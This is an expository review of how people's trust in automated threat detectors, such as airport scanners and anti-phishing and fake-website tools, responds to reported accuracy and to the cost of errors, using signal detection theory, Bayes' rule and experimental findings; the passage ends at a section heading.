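# How users' trust in automated threat detectors responds to reported accuracy and to the cost of detector errors

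## Detectors, their errors and what well-placed trust means

An automated threat detector sorts cases into dangerous and harmless and reports the result to a person. Examples include browser tools that flag fake websites, filters for phishing emails (messages that pose as a trusted sender in order to steal passwords or money), baggage scanners, mine-hunting sonars and intruder alarms. All of them make mistakes, because dangerous and harmless things can look alike to a detector. A person therefore usually makes the final decision and must judge how far to trust the detector.

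Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments on that decision for several decades. Participants typically learn a detector's accuracy from a stated figure or by using it, and the researchers record what participants say about their trust and what they do when an alarm sounds. Most of these detectors are simulations whose error rates the researchers set in advance. To judge whether a participant trusted a detector too much or too little, researchers need to work out the best response, using some basic probability and the costs involved.

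### Four outcomes and the figures that describe them

A detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, and a threat is either present or absent, so four outcomes are possible. The table shows them for 10,000 bags at an airport checkpoint where 1% of bags hold a threat. It uses rates from an example in *Not all information is equal* by Du, Huang and Yang (2019).

| | Threat present (100 bags) | No threat (9,900 bags) |
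|---|---|---|
| **Alarm (590 bags)** | Hit: 95 | False alarm: 495 |
| **Silence (9,410 bags)** | Miss: 5 | Correct rejection: 9,405 |

The hit rate is the share of threats that the detector flags, here 95 of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%, so the correct-rejection rate is 95%. Some authors use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which in this table would be 84%, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

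An officer who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the bag holds a threat. This probability is the positive predictive value, here 95 of 590 alarms, or 16%. The negative predictive value is the probability that a silent detector is right, here 9,405 of 9,410 bags, or 99.95%. Reliability, also called overall accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 95%. People quote this figure most readily, but on its own it is a poor guide when threats are rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 99% of these bags.

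Engineers can also describe the device apart from the place where it works. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s, treats the detector as a device that gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a cutoff. Scores for threats run higher on average than scores for harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart they lie; the criterion, written c, measures where the cutoff sits. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

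d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the airport detector, z(H) is 1.645 and z(F) is −1.645, so d′ is 3.29 and the criterion, c, is zero, which means the detector is not biased towards alarm or silence. A detector with a negative c raises alarms readily.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it doesn't change the detector's sensitivity, d′. If the airport makes the same detector stricter, so that it flags only 1% of harmless bags, false alarms fall from 495 to 99, but the hit rate falls to about 83% and misses rise from 5 to 17. The positive predictive value rises to about 46%. A detector with a higher d′ could reduce both kinds of error at once.

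### Why most alarms can be false

A hit rate of 95% and an alarm that is right 16% of the time sit together awkwardly, and many people take the one for the other. Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects them:

P(threat given alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

The numerator is the chance that a bag holds a threat and sets off the alarm. The denominator adds the chance that a bag is harmless and sets it off. Harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce far more false alarms than hits. Du and colleagues list several reasons why people find this hard: they may not know the base rate (the share of cases that really contain a threat), may neglect it when they do know it, and confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm.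 The researchers then tested which accuracy figure helps users most.

In almost every field, most alarms for rare dangers are false. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so uncommon that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found the same problem in very sensitive detectors with very strict cutoffs, and noted that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a name that dates back to Breznitz's work in the early 1980s.

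The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate as well as the detector. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) gave different groups the same simulated detector, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and varied only how often something was really wrong. As this base rate rose, the positive predictive value rose from 10% to 90% and the negative predictive value fell from 98% to 41%. A predictive value measured at one site is therefore a poor estimate of the value at a site with a different base rate.

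### When acting on an alarm pays

It does not follow that an officer should ignore an alarm that is wrong 84% of the time. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the positive predictive value, C_FA the cost of a needless response and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real threat, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A user who acts on the alarm wastes the effort with probability 1 − p, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. A user who ignores it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

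(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, a little under 5%, so the officer should respond to an alarm with a 16% chance of being real. Over the 590 alarms in the table, acting every time costs 495 units, while ignoring every alarm costs 1,900 (95 misses at 20 units each). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the officer would do better to ignore the same alarm. Acting becomes the better choice once a miss costs more than about 5.2 times as much as a false alarm.

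The same reasoning applies when the detector gives no alarm. Only 5 of the 9,410 bags that raise no alarm hide a threat, so searching them anyway is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 1,900 times as bad as a search. That ratio could be reasonable when the miss is a bomb on an aircraft and the search takes two minutes.

Du and colleagues set costs aside and inferred from their example that the officer need only check 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. This is hard to accept as advice because the officer cannot know which 16 to check.

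Medicine has used the same threshold for decades, in a model by Pauker and Kassirer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, from 2023, gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Often the user has a third option, which is to check before deciding. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for this case and credits it to Jessie Yang. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs C_check. Checking beats ignoring when C_check is less than p × C_miss, and beats acting at once when C_check is less than (1 − p) × C_FA. The user should therefore check when

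C_check / C_miss < p < 1 − C_check / C_FA

and otherwise act or ignore without checking. Say a needless response means clearing the checkpoint, at a cost of 1, a miss costs 20, and opening the bag costs 0.1. Checking is then best for any alarm with a predictive value between 0.5% and 90%. If opening the bag cost 0.9, the range would shrink to between 4.5% and 10%, and the officer should respond to the 16% alarm straight away. A medical test likewise splits the doctor's single threshold in two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) explains for tuberculosis: below the lower one the doctor rules the disease out, above the upper one the doctor treats, and in between comes the test.

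In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an alert at an Israeli cheese factory that signals when a milk tank is empty, after which the operator flushes it with detergent. About once a month across 30 tanks, a faulty sensor raises the alert for a tank that still holds milk, so the alert is right 99.975% of the time. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to check a tank that is in fact empty costs 750 shekels, because it delays production by 15 minutes.

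Operators also have their own memory of when they last filled a tank, which they estimate is about 90% accurate. Even when that memory contradicts the alert, the probability that the tank is empty is still 99.775%. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for going to look, so the operator should follow the alert even while doubting it.

### What people do with doubtful alarms

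The cost rule lets us judge whether people are wrong to ignore alarms. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. They could not check the alarms. Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so the threshold was 50%. For 35 of the students, at most half of the alarms were true. Sixteen of those 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, a cry-wolf effect. Under these payoffs, no other policy would have earned them more points on the alarms, and ignoring them freed time for a second task that also earned points.

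The other 16 students responded to some alarms and ignored others, which is more puzzling. Earlier researchers had seen people respond to about as many alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. Matching lowers the score. If 30% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 30% of them, 58% of the decisions will be right, whereas ignoring every alarm would get 70% right. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students compromised because they did not like to ignore alarms altogether. The students' response rates were mostly somewhat higher than matching would predict.

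The cry-wolf effect was much weaker in a later group that could check alarms against other data, even though each check took time from the other task. Making the checks more laborious did not bring the effect back, but adding a further task led people to ignore alarms again. This suggests that much of what looks like lost trust in a detector comes from lacking the means or time to tell true alarms from false ones.

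Schuler pooled published results from studies in which people handled alarms alongside another task. As the alarms' positive predictive value rose, people more often acted on them without checking and less often checked them. Above a predictive value of about 70%, acting without checking was more common than checking. This figure is weak evidence for a fixed threshold, because only three articles supplied the data on checking alarms and the threshold should shift with the costs.

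### Trust as an attitude, and what people do

All of this behaviour could be described without the word "trust". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Someone may trust a detector but not use it because there is no time, or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

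Experiments therefore need separate measures of trust and behaviour. A trust rating is what users report on a questionnaire or scale. For behaviour, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no action while the detector is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation.) Some researchers count only people who comply or rely without checking first, which gives lower rates. Others report an agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the user's answer matches the detector's. This is harder to interpret, because a user who ignores a good detector and checks for herself will still agree with it most of the time.

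In theory, compliance should follow the positive predictive value and reliance the negative predictive value. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) with 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit. Compliance behaved as expected and did not change with the negative predictive value, but reliance did not follow the theory. When only 75% of alarms were true, students gave no weight to an all-clear, although 90% of the all-clears were correct. False alarms had apparently undermined their confidence in the all-clears as well.

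Trust ratings can also differ from behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), asked 56 people to estimate how often the alarms were right and to mark their trust in them on a line. The share of alarms that people responded to correlated at 0.65 with their estimates but only 0.35 with their trust ratings, and trust did not account for the link between estimate and response. Trust was lowest where half of the alarms were true and higher where only 10% were. People seem to have rated how predictable the alarms were, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable. The groups had only ten to twelve people each, and the trust scale was a single line. The study almost certainly describes the same people as the first 2014 experiment, since the number of participants, the split between men and women and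 the mean age are identical, so it does not independently support the 2014 results.

### Calibration, overuse and underuse

Trust is well placed when it matches what the detector can do, a match Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and leads to misuse, which is Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) term for overreliance on automation. Distrust falls short of that capability and leads to disuse, their term for the neglect of automation. Lee and See give the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse, because they let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

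Lee and See add two properties relevant to experiments on accuracy. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a detector improves from 60% to 90% reliability and trust ratings barely change, resolution is poor, even if the average rating looks sensible. Specificity is whether users trust the right part of the machine at the right time, for instance by judging its alarms separately from its all-clears. The students who discounted accurate all-clears because of false alarms showed low specificity.

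Laboratory studies have found people relying on detectors both too much and too little. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students went on responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no information. In a study by Wiczorek and colleagues, students relied too little on the better detectors. These detectors had a sensitivity of 3.03, but students using them reached only 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second, so they would have done better to copy the detector's verdict every time.

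Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a detector can improve a person's performance. If the person and the detector each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity is at most about 1.3. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.5 raises the same person's sensitivity only to 1.08, so it adds almost nothing, and a person who trusts it too much will do worse than with no detector. When the detector is much better than the person, the risk is that the person will trust it too little.

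Underuse is not always the user's fault. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who chose the cutoff without considering the base rate. With the airport detector, for example, if officers act on every alarm and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, errors cost 595 units per 10,000 bags at the original cutoff and 439 at the stricter one, even though the stricter one lets 12 more threats through.

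A bad outcome does not prove that trust was badly calibrated either. Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy about an operator who followed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man had mostly acted correctly. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible and thought he should have consulted a colleague first, and the quality manager and the finance chief broadly agreed. Five people are too few to generalise from, but a workplace that blames operators like this gives them a personal reason to distrust even a very good detector.

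### How error costs change behaviour without changing belief

Under the cost rule, behaviour can also change while belief in the detector does not. Suppose an officer knows that the airport alarm is right 16% of the time. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless response, the threshold is about 5% and the officer should act. If it costs only three times as much, the threshold is 25% and the officer should ignore the alarm. Someone who watched only the officer's behaviour might wrongly conclude that the officer had lost trust in the alarm.

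This also holds for users who can examine the case themselves. Suppose the officer also looks at an X-ray image, which gives evidence independent of the detector. The table shows how strongly the image must point to a threat before the officer should act. A value of 5 means the image must be five times as likely to come from a dangerous bag as from a harmless one. A value below 1 means the officer should act even if the image looks somewhat harmless.

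| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | No detector | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.95 | 0.26 | 94 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.052 | 18.8 |

When the loss from a miss is five times as large, every value falls to a fifth, and the officer acts more readily in all three situations. The ratio between the values after silence and after an alarm is 361 in both rows. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best gap between the two cutoffs depends only on the quality of the detector, not on the payoffs. They use this gap to measure trust: a user trusts the detector too much if their gap is wider than the best one, and too little if it is narrower. By that measure, an officer who becomes more cautious by the same amount after alarms and after silence trusts the detector as much as before.

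Experiments on risk are rarely this easy to interpret. Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, so a participant who gives a lower trust rating when more is at stake may be responding to the stakes without having changed their opinion of the detector. Meyer and Kuchar also cite many studies in which people moved their cutoffs less than the base rate and payoffs called for, which researchers call "sluggish beta". If participants hardly react when errors become more costly, their trust may be steady, or they may underreact to costs of any kind.

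## Fake-website detectors with different accuracy and error costs

An experiment can separate trust in a detector from caution about costly errors by varying the detector's accuracy and the cost of its errors independently, and by also asking users about trust. Zahedi, Abbasi and Chen (2013) did this in *Design Elements that Promote the Use of Fake Website-Detection Tools*, using a simulated tool that warned shoppers about fake websites. They presented the paper at a workshop in 2011, and a longer journal article followed in 2015.

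The fake sites were either spoofed, imitating a real and usually well-known site, or concocted, belonging to a made-up business. Concocted sites have been harder for software to detect. AZProtect, a 2010 detector from some of the same researchers, caught 96% of spoofed sites but 87% of concocted ones, according to the literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026). People, however, are fooled more easily by spoofed sites, according to the team's project report to the US National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces.

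### Shopping at ten pharmacies

The participants were 437 students at a large university in the American Midwest, with an average age of 22. Each student's task was to buy Rogaine, a hair-regrowth product that costs about $30, for a grandfather. The researchers gathered 45 online pharmacies (15 legitimate, 15 spoofed and 15 concocted) and randomly assigned each student five legitimate sites and five fake ones. A student's fake sites were either all spoofed or all concocted. For each site, the student decided whether to visit it, then whether to look for the product and, if they found it, whether to buy it.

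A detection tool assessed the sites. It was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 60% for the rest. It took either one second or four, and an error lost the student either $10 or $1. The researchers combined these factors with two kinds of fake site to make 16 versions of the experiment, and randomly assigned each student to one. Each version had only about 27 students, but because every factor was crossed with every other, each accuracy level and each loss amount had about 218.

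The researchers scored all of a student's decisions about the ten sites and based the reward on that score. Students chose gift cards or course credit, but the researchers don't report how they converted scores into either. A student with the less accurate detector and the higher error cost could easily lose $40 in the task, but it isn't clear that anyone's gift card was reduced by that much. For students who chose course credit, a $10 error must have been deducted in points.

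Zahedi and colleagues don't mention giving these students a figure for the tool's accuracy. Whether the students were told or had to find out matters for the rest of the subject. After the task, they were asked to rate the tool's speed, its accuracy and the cost of one wrong decision from "what they had experienced", and the ratings differed between the groups as intended. So the students had noticed something from only ten verdicts each. Over ten verdicts, a tool that is right 90% of the time makes about one mistake, and a tool that is right 60% of the time makes about four.

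It is less clear how the students noticed the difference in accuracy, because the paper does not describe any feedback after each site. Without feedback, a student can only compare the tool's verdicts with her own impressions. Suppose she judges 70% of sites correctly and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. She will then agree with the better tool on 66% of sites (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and with the worse one on 54%, so a 30-point gap in accuracy produces only a 12-point gap in agreement. If the students had no feedback, they had only a weak signal of the tool's accuracy, which makes any effect of accuracy on their trust more impressive.

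The two accuracy levels were plausible for their time. AZProtect classified about 93% of sites correctly in 2010, and many tools in use were much worse. In 2007, Cranor and colleagues' *Phinding Phish* tested ten of them on 200 phishing addresses and 516 legitimate ones. Only one tool consistently caught more than 90% of the phishing sites, but it also flagged 42% of the legitimate ones.

That tool's accuracy also depends on the share of sites that are fake, which a single accuracy figure leaves out. If it caught exactly 90% of fakes, it would be right about 67% of the time on the mix of addresses in the 2007 test, 74% on the pharmacy experiment's mix of five fakes and five legitimate sites, and 58% if only one site in a hundred were fake. Zahedi and colleagues do not report how their tool's errors divided between misses and false alarms. A student whose 90% tool made exactly one mistake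 in ten must have met either a missed fake or a false alarm, which could be quite different experiences.

### What it costs to follow the tool

A student who always did what the tool advised would make exactly the tool's mistakes. The table gives the expected loss over ten sites.

| | $10 per error | $1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| **60% accurate** | $40 | $4 |
| **90% accurate** | $10 | $1 |

The cost of an error changed the expected financial loss tenfold, while the detector's accuracy changed it fourfold. Because these effects multiply, the more accurate detector reduces the expected loss by $30 when errors cost more, but by only $3 when they cost less.

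Students facing $10 errors had no more reason, at least in any simple sense, to be wary of the tool than students facing $1 errors. Every wrong decision cost a student the same amount, either $1 or $10, so under the cost rule the threshold for heeding a warning was 50% in both cases. Half of the sites were fake, so if the tool erred equally often on fake and legitimate sites, its warnings and all-clears were right 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the tool's accuracy. Both figures are above 50%, so a student with no other information should have followed either tool at either error cost.

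Of course, the students could look at the sites. Take again the student whose own judgement is right 70% of the time, and suppose that a pharmacy looks genuine to her but the tool flags it. With the worse tool, the odds that the site is fake are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.64

which is a probability of 39%, so she should overrule the warning. With the better tool the odds are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9

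or 79%, and she should give way. The price of an error appears in neither calculation. Accuracy should therefore have a large effect on how often she defers to the tool, and price should have none.

The cost of errors should affect how much effort she puts into checking. Her expected loss per site from blindly following the tool is a tenth of the figure in the table. When errors cost $10, that is $4 with the 60% tool and $1 with the 90% tool, and when they cost $1, it is 40 cents and 10 cents. If investigating the pharmacy would settle the question for certain, she should do it whenever she values the effort at less than her expected loss. If she values it at 50 cents, she should investigate with either tool when errors cost $10 and with neither when they cost $1. She would then accept the 60% tool's verdicts unchecked when errors cost $1 but double-check the 90% tool's when they cost $10,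 even though she knows which tool is better. Anyone who measured her trust by unchecked acceptance would wrongly conclude that she trusts the 60% tool more.

### Threat, coping and trust

Zahedi and colleagues started from protection motivation theory, Rogers's (1983) account of why people take precautions, rather than from expected losses. The theory describes two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, people consider susceptibility (how exposed they are to the harm) and severity (how bad it would be). In the coping appraisal, they consider response efficacy (whether the precaution works), self-efficacy (whether they can carry it out), and the effort, time and money it takes. The theory predicts that people protect themselves when the threat seems real and they feel able to deal with it. Someone who thinks that fake pharmacies are common and very harmful, but that warning tools are useless,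 may well not use one.

The researchers built this into the detection tool impact model. In this model, students' perceptions of the tool (how useful it is, how much effort it demands and how much its errors cost) shape their beliefs about susceptibility, severity and self-efficacy, and their trust in the detector. These four beliefs then shape how much students use the tool. Trust replaces response efficacy in Rogers's theory. The researchers measured the perceptions and beliefs with survey scales and estimated all the links together using structural equation modelling, which fits a set of linked regression equations to the correlations among the answers.

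| From | To | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Trust in the detector | Positive | Positive (0.89) |
| Perceived loss from errors | Trust in the detector | Negative | Negative (−0.07) |
| Usefulness | Self-efficacy | Positive | Positive |
| Perceived loss from errors | Self-efficacy | Negative | Negative |
| Effort the tool demands | Self-efficacy | Negative | Positive |
| Perceived loss from errors | Susceptibility | Positive | Positive |
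| Perceived loss from errors | Severity | Positive | Positive |
| Trust in the detector | Use | Positive | Positive |
| Self-efficacy | Use | Positive | Positive |
| Susceptibility | Use | Positive | Not significant |
| Severity | Use | Positive | Not significant |

Nine of the eleven links were statistically significant, and eight of those were in the predicted direction. The ninth was the opposite of what was predicted, as students who found the tool more demanding felt more capable. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that watching the tool work gave people a sense of power over the threat, which they compare to Iron Man's armour. Another possibility is that students who read the warnings carefully both reported more effort and had better grounds for confidence.

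A higher perceived loss from detector errors mainly lowered students' self-efficacy and made them feel more at risk, especially more susceptible, but it hardly changed their trust. This response is roughly what the arithmetic above supports, because students felt more exposed, with good reason, but did not conclude that the tool was much worse at spotting fakes.

Feeling exposed did not lead them to use the tool more, which does not fit protection motivation theory well. One possible explanation is that a sense of threat gives people a reason to use a detector but also makes them worse at dealing with the problem, so the two effects could cancel out. *Coping Responses in Phishing Detection*, a 2017 survey experiment with 547 US consumers, found that people who believed in their ability to detect phishing coped with it more constructively, while those who perceived a greater threat coped less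 well, partly because they were anxious. The pharmacy data can't show whether the effects cancelled out here.

### How much the 0.89 can bear

A path coefficient works like a slope. On the usual standardised scale, a student who rated the tool one standard deviation more useful than another student did, but perceived the same loss from errors, would on average trust it 0.89 standard deviations more. A student who perceived one standard deviation more loss, but rated the tool equally useful, would on average trust it 0.07 standard deviations less. If the two perceptions were uncorrelated, usefulness would account for about 79% of the variation in trust and perceived loss for about 0.5%.

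The coefficient of 0.89 relates the tool's perceived usefulness to trust, so it does not measure the effect of accuracy on trust. Zahedi and colleagues report that students judged the tool's usefulness by its accuracy, and that run time and price mattered far less. To estimate how accuracy affects trust, one has to multiply accuracy's effect on perceived usefulness by 0.89. If moving from the 60% tool to the 90% tool raised perceived usefulness by one standard deviation, trust would rise by 0.89 standard deviations. If it raised perceived usefulness by only 0.3, trust would rise by 0.27.

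The two steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. The study randomly assigned students to tools, so differences in perceived usefulness between the accuracy groups can be attributed to the tools' accuracy. The link between perceived usefulness and trust is a correlation, and students' general attitudes could explain it. A student inclined to trust software might have rated the tool as both trustworthy and useful, and one annoyed by the exercise might have rated it low on both. Collecting all the answers from the same people at about the same time makes this more likely.

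The researchers used scales on which people mark a point between two opposite words, partly to reduce artefacts of this kind. They also checked that answers to the questions about each belief correlated with one another more closely than the belief correlated with any other. Still, a path of 0.89 implies that usefulness and trust correlated at about 0.9, which makes the two sets of answers nearly interchangeable. It is therefore hard to tell whether students trusted the tool because they found it useful or rated it highly on both measures because they liked it.

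This also affects the −0.07 estimate for perceived loss. The model attributes nearly all the variation in trust to usefulness, which leaves little for perceived loss to explain. If expensive errors made the tool seem less useful, that part of their effect would be counted under usefulness. Comparing the average trust of the 218 or so students who faced $10 errors with that of the students who faced $1 errors would avoid this problem. Groups of this size would reliably reveal a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The workshop paper does not include this comparison or the equivalent one for accuracy.

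Another gap in the model is that it treats usefulness and loss as separate influences that add up, whereas a student who thought about her losses would have combined them. Going from $1 to $10 per error costs her $36 more over ten sites with the 60% tool but only $9 more with the 90% tool, so the increase should matter four times as much to her with the worse tool. If the cost per error affected trust only in the 60% tool, an additive model would average the two effects into a single small coefficient, so −0.07 might be hiding a moderate effect in half of the sample. The effect might equally be very small for both tools.

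### What shoppers did with correct warnings

*Impact of anti-phishing tool performance on attack success rates* (Abbasi, Zahedi and Chen, 2012) examined users' behaviour in an experiment with over 400 participants and the same two accuracy levels. Given the similar numbers, these may well be the same students. Participants with the 90% tool were better at telling legitimate sites from phishing sites, visited fewer of the phishing sites and were less willing to buy from them. Because the researchers set the accuracy, these results are firmer evidence that accuracy matters than the path from usefulness to trust is.

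The same participants ignored many correct warnings. Even with the better tool, they detected phishing sites at a rate about 15% below the tool's own rate. On average, they visited 74% to 83% of the phishing sites and were willing to do business with up to a quarter of them. If each tool was equally accurate on phishing and legitimate sites, someone who always followed its warnings would have visited 10% of the phishing sites with the better tool and 40% with the worse one.

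Some of those visits were probably attempts to check a warning rather than failures of trust, since the obvious way to check is to open the site. That would explain how people could recognise most of the fakes and still visit most of them. These visits were harmless in the laboratory, but outside it a visit can be enough to infect a computer. The purchases are harder to excuse, because by then the shoppers had both the tool's result and their own inspection, and those with the better tool should have given its warnings more weight. Students who relied too little on good detectors in Wiczorek and colleagues' image-search task made the same mistake.

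Working detectors produced a similar pattern. Hydari and colleagues summarise a 2015 study in which Abbasi, Zahedi and others tested a new classifier that correctly classified 97% of 4,050 websites. In a trial with 120 people, those who used it visited 37% to 41% of the phishing sites, compared with 60% to 82% for people using AZProtect or a browser's built-in filter. The better tool reduced visits considerably, but its users still opened more than a third of the phishing sites.

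In a more recent study, *It's not just about accuracy*, Schuetz, Steelman and Syler (2022) also found that people relied more on an anti-phishing tool when it was more accurate. People also wanted to know how the tool worked, according to *Phishing for Billions*, a summary on the security-research website SoS-VO.

### Banks, and the trouble with speed

*Fake-Website Detection Tools* (Zahedi, Abbasi and Chen, 2015), the journal article, covered online banks as well as pharmacies. Much as in the workshop paper, accuracy led to favourable beliefs about the tool, and those beliefs led people to rely on it. Reliance here means students' self-reported use of the tool in general. People who reported more reliance also protected themselves better against the fake sites, a result the workshop paper had not shown.

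The mediating belief was called trust in the detector in 2011 and response efficacy, the belief that the tool works, in 2015. A publication list on the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *A User-Centric Approach to the Design of Intelligent Fake Website Detection Systems* page gives the 2015 article an alternative subtitle, about elements that "Promote Trust and Use", whereas the published subtitle refers to use and performance. Response efficacy is arguably the better name, because a student who has seen ten verdicts from an anonymous program has little basis for any attitude towards it beyond an estimate of how well it works. If the scales mostly measured perceived effectiveness, and little of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust, it is not surprising that the cost of an error barely affected the scores.

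The two versions report fairly similar findings on the cost of detector error. Zahedi and colleagues write in 2015 that it had "profound impacts on threat perceptions", so expensive errors still made people feel more threatened when banks were included. This finding is about how people see the danger, and it isn't evidence that expensive errors destroy trust in detectors.

The studies differ on how much a detector's speed matters. The workshop paper gave run time a minor role, and more effort even went with more confidence. The 2015 article lists speed alongside accuracy as a source of response efficacy. *Trust calibration of automated security IT artifacts* (Chen, Zahedi and Abbasi, 2021) analysed an experiment with 865 participants, two domains (banks and pharmacies) and the same other factors. Hydari and colleagues report that run time was not significant in that analysis. The difference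 between one second and four adds up to half a minute over ten sites, which is perhaps too small to have a stable effect. If so, the apparent importance of run time may depend on which beliefs a model includes.

The effects of accuracy and error cost were more consistent in the 2021 analysis. Higher accuracy raised what Chen and colleagues call trust calibration, and more severe outcomes lowered it. People with more calibrated trust relied on the tool more and avoided more phishing sites. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the pharmacy half of the data is probably the original experiment analysed again. The total of 865 is almost twice the original 437, and the design is the same with banks added.

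In Lee and See's sense of "calibration", a student who thinks a 60% tool is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so better accuracy should not in itself improve calibration. A measure that rises with accuracy and falls with severity behaves more like a level of trust. If the 2021 result is read that way, it agrees in direction with the −0.07, with people trusting the same tool somewhat less when more is at stake.

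### Small stakes and a single price

Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied students, that the workshop version covered only pharmacies and that their tool ran outside a normal browser. Students in their early twenties may be more at ease with software than most people, and few have much experience buying hair-loss treatment for a relative. The researchers later studied employees. *The Phishing Funnel Model* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) reports field experiments in two organisations, one of which involved 1,218 employees over three months. Warnings based on predictions of who was likely to fall for a site led to three to six times fewer transactions with phishing sites than in the comparison groups. This is good evidence that warnings can work on people at their jobs, but the researchers did not test how trust responds to a detector's accuracy or to the cost of its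 errors.

The small stakes limit what varying the cost of errors could show. The difference was $9 per error in a game, and the money may have been converted into course credit, whereas a real fake website could empty someone's bank account. A weak response to this difference may mean that trust does not depend on the cost of errors, or only that participants had little to lose.

Raising the sums would not be enough, because the experiment set the same penalty for every wrong decision. A real shopper who buys from a fake pharmacy can lose her money and her card details, whereas after a false alarm about a genuine one she only spends a few minutes finding another shop. Suppose a miss cost $10 and a false alarm $1. She should then avoid any site with more than a 9% chance of being fake. If half of the sites are fake, a site that the 90% tool has passed still has a 10% chance of being fake,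 so she should avoid it even if she judges the tool's accuracy correctly.

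## Phishing-email detectors: stated reliability against experience

It is unclear how shoppers in the fake-website experiments learned how accurate their tool was. Psychologists studying phishing emails have varied how people learn a detector's reliability, telling some people and letting others find out by using it.

Telling people a figure, such as a detector's reliability, is called description. Feedback means letting people judge cases and telling them after each decision whether it was right. The distinction comes from research on gambles, where people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn the odds by playing. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

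A figure is available before the first email arrives, but users have to take it on faith, and it doesn't reveal which kind of error the detector makes. Feedback is slower and depends on luck, though less than one might expect. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a detector is right 90% or 60% of the time. Each correct verdict multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each error multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. After 20 emails with two errors, the odds in favour of 90% are

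1.5¹⁸ × 0.25² ≈ 92 to 1

With eight errors in twenty emails, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of 60% accuracy. Twenty emails are plenty to tell these detectors apart if the user learns the right answer each time. A single error also outweighs three correct verdicts, so some loss of trust after an error is reasonable.

Feedback also shows users how accurate they are on their own. A user who is told that a detector is right 60% of the time can't tell whether to defer to it unless she knows whether she is right more often without it.

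### A figure raised ratings and feedback changed behaviour

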